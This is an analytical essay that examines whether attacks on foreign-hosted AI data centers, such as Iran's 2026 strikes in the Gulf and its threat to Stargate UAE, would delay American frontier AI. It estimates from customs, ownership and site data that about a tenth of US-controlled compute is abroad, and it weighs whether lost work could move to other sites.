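# Would destroying foreign-hosted compute slow American frontier AI?

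## The argument for striking compute abroad, and what it assumes

American technology companies train and run AI on very large collections of specialised chips, whose computing capacity is called compute. Some of these chips are in data centers outside the United States, where an enemy could destroy them without attacking American territory. Would that slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the work of building their successors? And would a rival country gain useful time, or only provoke a response?

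Events in the Persian Gulf have made both questions practical. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In March 2026, after war broke out, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September the Emirates were likely to spread the later phases over several sites and were considering air defenses and underground construction, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits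 Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

### What a data center holds and what compute does

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and sites, describes these centers in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The chips sit close together in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fast connections let thousands of chips work on one problem, liquid cools them, and generators supply power during outages. The largest sites need around a gigawatt, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Under the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, building a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment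 costs about $38 billion. Some $26 billion of that buys servers and networking, and the rest covers buildings, land and utility works.

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. It adds up the operations per second that a site's chips can perform and divides the total by the figure for one Nvidia H100, about two quadrillion simple operations per second. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data center, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

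Companies use this capacity in three main ways. The first is training, which produces or improves a model. A model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights. According to Epoch AI, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceX's AI division), took about 500 trillion trillion operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would finish in 29 days at full rated speed, but real runs are much slower. At a third of the rated speed, the same job would take about three months.

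Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, carry out a task or generate data. Research compute goes to experiments and trial runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 percent of their R&D compute budgets on final runs. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

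The three uses overlap. A model that writes training data for its successor is doing both inference and research, and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, consists largely of inference. So knowing that a data center runs inference is not enough to tell whether losing it would slow frontier work.

More compute tends to give better models in several ways. A bigger model trained on more data makes fewer errors, and the improvement is fairly smooth but has diminishing returns, so each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. More research compute lets a developer test more ideas and try them at a realistic scale. More inference compute lets a model work longer on a hard problem. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the growth of training runs and of total research capacity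 "a crucial ingredient" in the improvement of AI. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 the company divided it about evenly between inference and everything on the research side.

Companies put compute abroad in large part because of power. Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), points to slow grid connections, permits and local opposition in the United States, while some foreign governments offer abundant energy, quick approval and subsidies. Gulf states also bring investment money. Brookings adds that inference benefits from being near users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. The benefit of being near users is doubtful for chatbots, because by Epoch AI's arithmetic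 a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, and a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

"American compute" can mean chips located in the United States, owned by American companies or used by American developers, and the three give different totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 72 and 71 percent figures are close by coincidence, since those companies own chips in many countries and other owners have chips in America. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the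 world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half.

A data center's location, the owner of its chips and the company that uses them can each be in different hands or countries. Amazon, an American company, owns data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both rent nearly all their compute, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although it competes with them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42, an Emirati company, as the likely owner of the chips at that site, so OpenAI would be renting from a foreign company on foreign soil. If someone destroyed the site, G42 would lose the hardware and OpenAI would lose the use of it.

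Chips that OpenAI operates for Emirati ministries count as compute in American use, but they may add nothing to the next American model. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the cluster as the first partnership in a program that helps governments build their own AI capability, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

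US-controlled compute is the sensible measure of what American developers could lose in an attack. It is the capacity that American companies own or have secured by long-term contract, wherever it is located. This includes Stargate UAE once it is running, but not a data center that a foreign company fills with American chips for its own customers.

### Seven premises

Nobody needs a theory to see that destroying an expensive building hurts its owner. The claim that it would hold back American AI, to an attacker's benefit, takes a good deal more. Laid out in full, it runs:

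1. A large share of US-controlled compute is abroad.
2. That compute does work that frontier progress needs.
3. Other sites cannot take the work over.
4. The companies cannot replace the lost capacity quickly.
5. The loss therefore costs American developers months.
6. The attacker can use those months.
7. The attacker's gain exceeds the cost of the response.

The first four assumptions concern the size of the loss and how long it lasts. Each is a matter of degree, and one can partly make up for another. A small share of compute would matter if it did something that no other site could do, and a large share would matter less if new chips arrived within weeks. The fifth does not simply follow from these, because it requires converting lost chips into months of lost progress. With diminishing returns to compute, losing a tenth of its chips does not set a developer back by a tenth on any obvious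 measure. The last two concern the attacker. A country with no frontier developer of its own, which means nearly every country except China, would gain little from an American delay.

Strategists distinguish denial, which removes an opponent's ability to do something, from punishment, which inflicts pain so that an opponent who could still do it chooses differently. An attacker that wants to get ahead of the United States in AI by destroying foreign data centers is attempting denial, which requires all seven premises to hold. If little compute is abroad, the attacker destroys little. If the foreign sites mostly serve customers, the attack slows service but doesn't delay the next model. If developers can move urgent work to sites in the United States, only less urgent work is delayed. If they can quickly replace what was destroyed, the loss is temporary. Even if American developers lose several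 months, a rival short of chips may be unable to close the gap in that time, and one that does may still suffer retaliation that outweighs the gain.

Long chains of premises like this one are weaker than they seem. Suppose a confident attacker gives each of the seven premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all seven are true is then 0.8^7, or about 21 percent. The numbers are invented, but the same multiplication applies to whatever probabilities the evidence supports.

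The attacker also has to judge most of this from outside. Epoch AI, which studies these data centers, notes that developers' arrangements to rent them are often secret. A government with good intelligence may know more, but one without it could unknowingly destroy many chips that were serving shoppers and office workers.

### Punishment and signals need much less

An attack meant as punishment doesn't depend on the first six premises. The target has to be valuable to someone whose decisions the attacker wants to change, and the attacker has to be able to bear the response, which is a version of the seventh premise. It makes no difference whether the chips were training a frontier model or storing payroll records. An attack meant to signal what a country is willing to do requires even less, since visible damage is enough.

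Iran's conduct in 2026 fits this description better than it fits denial. Tehran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes, and according to Brookings, Iranian state media explained the choice of the Bahrain facility by its role in supporting American military and intelligence operations, not by a wish to hold back the next generation of models. The threat to Stargate UAE is a clearer example, because the site had no working chips when Iran's armed forces issued the threat in April, so there was no compute to deny. Epoch AI still listed the site's compute as zero in mid-November and expected the first 200 megawatts in December. The Emirates nevertheless began redesigning a national project, at a cost that Reuters could not determine. It is also unknown whether the new layout will delay the later phases. If it does, Iran will have kept some future compute from OpenAI as a by-product.

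A state has attacked data centers and may well do so again, but this is poor evidence that such attacks slow frontier AI, because a government can have other good reasons to carry them out.

Coercion and denial overlap in one doctrine, which is to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. The threat is meant to influence the rival's decisions, as a threat of punishment is, but it is effective only if the sabotage would set the project back. The doctrine therefore also depends on the first five premises.

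### How American analysts frame the risk

Before the war, the worry in Washington was largely about the host countries. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing data center partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the American lead in compute. The discussion also covered spying and sabotage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* said AI data centers were likely tempting targets for China and Russia.

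Brookings now groups the dangers of hosting abroad into four categories. The first is compromise of what a site contains, through theft of model weights, sabotage or covert access. The second is jurisdiction, because a host government may have legal power to demand data or alter operations. The third is dependency, because a host with a significant part of the American AI industry on its territory gains leverage in any later dispute. The fourth is physical attack. As the seven premises make clear, theft has an advantage over destruction for a rival developer. A country that copies a model's weights has the model, but one that destroys the chips only gains time and must still build its own.

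Brookings expects data centers to attract adversaries who want to "disrupt economies, signal political intent, or impose costs on rivals". An attacker could achieve any of these aims even if most of the seven premises were false. Elsewhere Brookings comes close to the argument from denial, warning that loss of access to a site could quickly become a strategic disadvantage and that training clusters are "costly and slow to reconstitute". It doesn't quantify either claim, which is reasonable for a paper meant to define a problem. Studies of how likely and how severe the various threats are should follow over nine months, and Brookings wants them to establish which work can safely go to which countries, and under what conditions. The paper does not estimate how much American compute is abroad now, or how many months of delay its loss would cause.

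## How much American-controlled AI compute sits outside the United States

The first premise is that a large share of US-controlled AI compute is abroad. No company or government publishes a list of these chips by country, so the share has to be inferred from customs records, estimates of who bought the chips, and satellite images of the biggest sites. Together, these sources suggest that at most a fifth is abroad, and a tenth is a better guess.

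### What customs records show

In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that estimates how the world's AI chips are divided among countries. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Packaging joins a finished processor to its memory and adds the connections it needs to work in a server. When a chip then goes to Texas, Finland or Malaysia, alone or inside a server, someone has to declare it as an import. Adding up each country's imports therefore gives a first estimate of where the chips went. Chinese factories also make AI chips for the home market, which may never pass through customs, so Epoch AI adds domestic production.

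Customs forms record the type and value of goods, not H100-equivalents. Converting these records to H100-equivalents requires assumptions about which chips were shipped, and the result can differ a lot from a simple chip count. For example, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it depends more on slower chips, according to a Taiwanese news article about the explorer, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

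Of the compute since 2022, 72 percent is in the United States, about 10 percent is in China, and the remaining 18 percent is in all other countries combined.

The Taiwanese article also reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. That figure is less certain than the 72 percent for the whole period, because Epoch AI's own summary of the explorer gives only the latter and the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. But the 78 percent fits the trend in ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers' share of world compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

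### A ceiling of 20 percent

The customs figures give an upper limit. Suppose American companies control every AI chip in the United States, every chip in the remaining 18 percent, and none in China. Foreign-hosted compute as a share of all US-controlled compute is then:

18 / (72 + 18) = 20 percent

Assuming that American companies control all of the 18 percent is very generous, because it means that no European university, Japanese telecom company, Indian cloud provider or Gulf investment fund has any AI chips of its own. If American companies control half of the 18 percent, the foreign share of American-controlled compute is 9 / (72 + 9), or 11 percent. If they control a third, it is 8 percent.

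More of the newest chips went to the United States, but how much that lowers the ceiling depends on China's share. If the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026 and China took 10 percent, other countries got 12 percent, and the ceiling for new compute is 12 / 90, or 13 percent. But China may well have taken less than 10 percent. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Beijing has been slow to approve imports. If China took only 5 percent, other countries got 17 percent and the ceiling is 18 percent, only slightly below the 20 percent for the whole period. The American share could therefore have risen mostly at China's expense, with little change in the foreign-hosted share.

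### Why the true share is probably lower

Much of the compute outside the United States and China belongs to non-American owners. National supercomputers and local cloud companies' chips don't count as US-controlled unless an American company has secured them by long-term contract. Nobody has published how much of the 18 percent is US-controlled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, assigns a significant minority of world compute to "Other", a category for owners too small or too obscure to list separately. Some of these owners are American, but many presumably are not.

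Chinese companies also rent capacity in third countries, so some of these chips work for America's main rival.

Smuggling also lowers the true figure. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, and traders have evaded the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

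Chips smuggled into China may appear in another country's customs records, such as Malaysia's, but not in China's. In the worst case, the explorer misses all of them. China's 10 percent would then cover only the legal two thirds of its compute, and the smuggled third would be another 5 percent of the world total, which would have to come out of the 18 percent attributed to other countries. The ceiling would fall to 13 / (72 + 13), or 15 percent. The real correction is probably smaller, because some smuggled servers appear in Chinese records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, so relying on the Malaysian figure would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

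Chips shipped abroad may also sit unused. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

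Other errors would raise the 20 percent ceiling. Foreign companies own some of the chips in American data centers, so the US-controlled total is smaller and the share of it located abroad is larger. The effect is slight. If foreigners control 4 of the 72 points, the ceiling rises to 21 percent. Re-exports could matter more. A company may import servers into the United States, test or configure them there, and send them on to a site in another country. If the explorer wrongly counted 5 points' worth of such chips as located in the United States, the true split would be 67 and 23, and the ceiling would be 26 percent. There is no particular reason to think the error is that large, but the 20 percent ceiling depends on the customs data being right.

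### Checking the estimate against ownership

Epoch AI's ownership database estimates who owns AI chips, regardless of which country the chips are in. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the middle result. A chip that Amazon rents to Anthropic counts as Amazon's. Epoch AI has not tried to estimate where each owner's chips are, though it notes that building abroad is "fairly common" for the American hyperscalers.

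In principle, one can combine the two databases and find the foreign part by subtraction. American companies' chips abroad are all the chips they own, minus the ones they own at home. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of world compute. Let *x* be the percentage belonging to other American companies, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Let *y* be the percentage that foreign companies own inside the United States. The part of world compute that American companies own abroad is then:

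(71 + *x*) − (72 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − 1

Suppose *x* is 8 and *y* is 2, which are reasonable guesses. American companies would then own 79 percent of the world's compute, with 9 percent of the world's compute both American-owned and located abroad. About 11 percent of American-owned compute would therefore be abroad. Assuming that Americans control half of the compute outside the United States and China gives the same answer.

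The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting one large, uncertain number from another leaves a small and very uncertain one. If the hyperscalers' true share were 74 percent, American companies would have 15 percent of their chips abroad. If it were 68 percent, they would have 8 percent. The databases also cover slightly different periods, and the ownership figures can include chips that aren't running yet, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to a server assembler and the chips may not run for months. Subtraction can't settle whether the foreign share is 8 or 15 percent, but it does make 30 or 40 percent very hard to believe.

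### The largest sites, and what is known by region

Satellite images and building permits give a more direct view, but only of big sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes the July version of Epoch AI's site database, which covered 27 percent of world compute across just over 60 sites, three of them in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By mid-November it had 96 sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

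Construction alone can hardly explain why the share of the world's AI compute covered by Epoch AI's database rose from 27 to 44 percent in two months, so Epoch AI must have been adding sites that already existed. The database still left out more than half of the world's AI compute. The missing sites are probably foreign more often than the included ones, since researchers looking for the largest sites find mostly American ones. Counting only the sites in the database would therefore understate the foreign share.

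Earlier research on clusters, groups of chips wired together to work as one machine, gives a similar picture but leaves a smaller share for other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75 percent of cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, with traditional supercomputing powers such as Britain, Germany and Japan now marginal. That leaves 10 percent for everyone else, so at most 10 / 85, or 12 percent, of American-controlled cluster performance sits abroad. The difference from the customs-based 20 percent makes sense if countries other than the United States and China tend to have smaller installations, which a list of large clusters would miss. Large clusters are arguably more relevant to frontier AI.

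Data are sparse below the level of national totals. Europe is the best documented region. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent in 2025. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appeared to hold less compute than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

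There is no comparable figure for the rest of Asia, the Gulf, or the Americas outside the United States. By elimination, these regions would have had about half of the 10 percent left over in the cluster data, or somewhat more.

No attack would hit all foreign-hosted compute at once. The 20 percent ceiling covers all of it, from Canada to Japan, and an enemy in one region could reach only part of it. If the European Union had as much as 5 percent of world compute and American companies controlled every chip there, those chips would be at most about 6 percent of the compute these companies control worldwide. The European figure is the only regional one with any real evidence behind it.

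### Planned clusters that look like existing ones

Some published rankings suggest that far more compute is abroad. A ranking from Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, puts the United States first with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million, and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. Taken at face value, these figures mean the two Gulf states together have about three quarters as much compute as the United States.

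The figures for the Emirates are inconsistent. Voronoi gives the country about 188,000 chips. For those to equal 23 million H100s, each would have to match about 122 H100s, but the best chips of the time matched only a few. The ranking probably includes the computing power of planned clusters that have no published chip count yet, so most of the Emirates' 23 million H100-equivalents existed only as announcements.

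The American figure has a milder form of the same defect, with about seven H100-equivalents per chip. The total is also far too high. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents made up 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world had roughly 11 to 17 million. Even the more careful site counts may overstate working compute. Liang reports that the sixty-odd sites of July 2026 had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, around three times the amount seven months earlier, so the 12 million probably includes capacity that was still under construction.

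The Federal Reserve (2026) avoids mixing existing AI clusters with planned ones. Its charts by country show existing systems in one panel, with data through July 2025, and planned expansion through 2030 in another. The staff warn that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, and they leave China out of the second panel because too little is known about its plans. The 2030 total still needs caution because it includes planned clusters with no stated year, which often lack power, financing or a customer.

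Europe's program for AI "gigafactories" shows how long it can take to get from an announcement to a data center. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the program. The same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

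### Stargate UAE

The largest foreign plan, which Iran threatened, is the Abu Dhabi campus, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Stargate UAE accounts for one gigawatt of that, and its first stage has 200 megawatts.

At the end of 2025, the Abilene site had 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which used slightly more than 200 megawatts. Each chip is worth about two and a half H100s at rated speed, so a similar installation in Abu Dhabi would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee and about 15 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips would do more with the same power. The data center would be valuable, but on its own it would add only one or two percent to the world's end-of-2025 total. The full campus would be 25 times as large.

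The war began before any of this was running, and it made building in the region harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insurers also reduced the amounts they would cover. Fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where construction materials arrive, and some developers changed their rules on working in person.

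The dispersed and hardened layout that the Emirates were considering by September would cost more to build, but the increase might be affordable. A gigawatt of AI data center costs roughly $38 billion, of which about $12 billion is for things other than servers and networking. If stronger construction raised that $12 billion by a fifth, the whole project would cost about 6 percent more. The delay from finding new sites and bringing power to each could be a bigger problem than the expense.

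OpenAI had reportedly still not signed a lease for the Stargate UAE site by September 2026. The chips there will probably belong to G42, so they would count as US-controlled only if OpenAI or another American company signed a long-term contract to use them. Until then, the site belongs in the foreign-owned part of the 18 percent, even after the chips start running. Destroying them would be unlikely to set OpenAI back while it has no firm right to use them.

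By mid-November, a year and a half after its announcement, the best-known example of American AI compute abroad had added nothing to the foreign share. Its first 200 megawatts were not due until December.

### Where the next data centers will go

The current split between domestic and foreign compute could change quickly because most of the chips that will be in use in 2030 do not exist yet. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, the stock at the end of 2026 will be a sixteenth of the stock at the end of 2030, even if every old chip keeps running. The foreign share in 2030 will therefore depend almost entirely on where companies build between now and then.

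Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied what determines where companies build by modelling the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The model included construction, equipment, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time until the data center starts working. That time mattered most: a year's delay reduced the American data center's value by $543 million, or more than 5 percent, whereas doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. Chips and servers make up most of the expense and have similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labor saves little, while each idle month loses nearly $200 million in revenue.

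The Emirates attracted American companies in the first place because data centers could start sooner there. In the model, they start about 22 months after approval, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Before accounting for the war, a data center in the Emirates was worth 3.5 percent more in the model than one in the United States. Most other countries did worse because their data centers took longer to start, even when they had cheaper labor or a cooler climate.

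War easily removes that small advantage. With a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment, the Emirati data center falls to 1.7 percent below the American one. In the long-war scenario, with a one-year delay, a 20 percent rise in costs and insurance at 1 percent, it falls to 7.8 percent below, and the Emirates drop from first place to sixth. Both scenarios assume much cheaper insurance than the $5 million per $100 million, or 5 percent, that insurers reportedly asked after the fighting began. That was a panic price and may not last, but if prices stayed near it, the long-war scenario would be too optimistic.

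But the American position is fragile too, because a one-year delay to the American data center would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. New data centers in parts of Northern Virginia, which already has many, wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Many American developers avoid the wait by generating power on site with gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028.

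Local opposition could add to the delays. AIAIAI.FYI cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. In November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported.

It is hard to say how much of this will push companies abroad. A company that one town refuses does not have to build abroad if another county or state will take its data center, and the model's 24-month figure already assumes a favorable place such as Texas. In November, AIAIAI.FYI listed eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 large sites running or under construction, though its hand-checked list of disputed projects surely misses many. Any effect would not show up yet, because sites take about two years to go from approval to operation. The chips that entered the United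 States in early 2026 mostly went to sites approved around 2024, and the ballot measures of November 2026 would begin to affect the share in late 2028.

The US government expects the American share to grow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that the United States would command about 80 percent of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). "Command" could refer to ownership or location, and a Treasury secretary has an incentive to be optimistic about American investment. If he meant location, the prediction would be a modest extension of the recent trend.

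The table compares that forecast with the existing data and with a hypothetical case in which American building slows sharply. The last two columns give foreign-hosted compute as a share of all US-controlled compute, first if American companies control all compute outside the United States and China, then if they control half of it.

| Case | US share of world compute | China | Other countries | Foreign-hosted share, if US companies control all of "other" | If they control half |
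|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% | 20% | 11% |
| Large clusters, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 75% | 15% | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Bessent's forecast for 2028, with China still at 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| American building slows (invented) | 65% | 10% | 25% | 28% | 16% |

Even in the last case, at least 72 percent of US-controlled compute would be in the United States. No published forecast comes near putting half of it abroad, and American allies' plans are mostly too small and too late to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that the gigawatt-scale projects in Australia and France will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

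The Gulf is the region most able to change how much American-controlled compute is abroad, since it has energy, money and governments that can build fast. But Epoch AI doubts that it would ever host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. Suppose it did reach 10 percent, with the United States at 70, China at 10 and all other countries at 10. If American companies controlled all the capacity in the United States and the Gulf, and half of that in the other countries, 18 percent of their compute would be abroad. This is below the present ceiling, but two thirds of the foreign-hosted compute, or about 12 percent of everything American companies control, would be within range of a single regional power. No region outside the United States is known to host close to that share today.

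## What the foreign data centers do, and whether other sites could take over

Losing a tenth of US-controlled compute would be serious if those chips trained the next models, but much less so if they answered customers' questions. Premise 2 is that foreign-hosted compute does work that frontier progress depends on. Even if that is true, the loss would slow progress only if premise 3 also holds, because developers can move essential work to other sites.

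### Where the training sites are

The five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. Colossus 2 is the largest, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (1.02 million H100-equivalents), the Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000).

Epoch AI could have missed a very large foreign data center, since its database probably covers a little less than half of the world's AI compute. But it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so where the researchers looked probably doesn't fully explain the American lead in the ranking.

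The hardest foreign site to interpret is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that this campus has 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the first stage of Stargate UAE is expected to have. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips and doesn't name a user, so the campus could be serving an American developer, a Chinese one or neither.

More is known about OpenAI's foreign projects, and they don't look like training sites. Stargate UAE, still not running in mid-November, is meant largely to serve Emirati agencies and companies. In 2025, OpenAI announced a site in Norway that was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, but it never reached an agreement for the capacity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European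 Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI also stepped back from a British project, and that Google is taking over a London data center from the same builder. OpenAI went on building frontier models without the Norwegian or British site.

There is no good public evidence that any foreign site trains an American frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none does, because developers often keep their rental arrangements secret. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that American companies can use their foreign data centers to earn revenue, advance their own research or generate synthetic training data, but doesn't report how much of each they do. Most likely, the largest training runs take place in the United States, while foreign sites mainly serve customers and do an unknown amount of research.

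### Why inference spreads out and training doesn't

Before ChatGPT, companies had a strong reason to put data centers near their users, because milliseconds matter in online gaming, stock trading, fraud detection and video streaming (Fortune, 2025). Distance matters less for language models, which take far longer to write an answer than a signal takes to cross an ocean. It still matters for spoken conversation, where people notice short pauses. Delays can also add up for an AI agent that works on a user's computer and consults a distant model hundreds of times, although 200 round trips of a tenth of a second add only 20 seconds to a task that may take an hour.

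Law is often a stronger reason than speed to use a local data center. Data-residency rules require certain data to stay in a particular country or region, and enterprise contracts in regulated sectors already specify physical locations, according to Martin Cid Magazine. A European hospital may be unable to send patient records to Texas, however fast the connection. Governments can also be concerned about where their data is stored. The Straits Times reported that the Emirates are considering putting the facilities with their most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

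Training can run far from users because none of them is waiting for an answer. Its chips do need to be close to one another, because they exchange results every few seconds or faster and the whole group waits for the slowest. A developer can send the training data once and then leave the run going for months wherever there is enough power. A training cluster could therefore in principle be built in Abu Dhabi, but with five huge sites available in the United States, American developers don't have to put their largest runs there.

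### How inference abroad could still matter

Customers pay for a growing part of frontier AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and demand exceeded its capacity. OpenAI told investors in April that compute was "now a product constraint", according to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much with twice the compute. Huang sells the chips, so he may be exaggerating the ratio, but more compute would surely increase their revenue. A developer that can't serve its customers loses money it could have spent on training, and may lose the customers to a competitor.

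But this effect takes time, because developers have cash, credit and investors, and they sign contracts for chips years ahead. An August 2026 case study by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth in compute. A few months of lower foreign revenue would therefore probably not stop a training run that a developer already had the chips for. A long outage that scared off investors could have a larger effect.

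The more direct argument is that research itself uses inference, both in reinforcement learning and when researchers use models to write code and run experiments. Any site that runs coding agents for these researchers is therefore being used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last long, and it is weak evidence of how much compute the agents use now.

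Reinforcement learning is probably the frontier work best suited to a distant site. The site has to receive new weights from time to time and send back the model's attempts at its tasks, which are mostly text. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer that in 80 seconds, so a foreign site could easily keep up with the updates.

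But work that can run in Malaysia because it needs little communication with data centers in Texas can just as easily run in Ohio. Huge, tightly connected training runs are the hardest work to move, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, those are already in the United States. Premise 2 is therefore partly true, but mostly for work that makes premise 3 doubtful.

### How developers would move the work

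Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the models that run in it. A developer keeps copies of the weights at every site that serves the model. During training it also saves checkpoints, which record the weights and everything else the run needs to continue. If a recent checkpoint exists at another site, the developer loses only the work done since that checkpoint, typically hours, plus the time it takes to find chips for the rest of the run.

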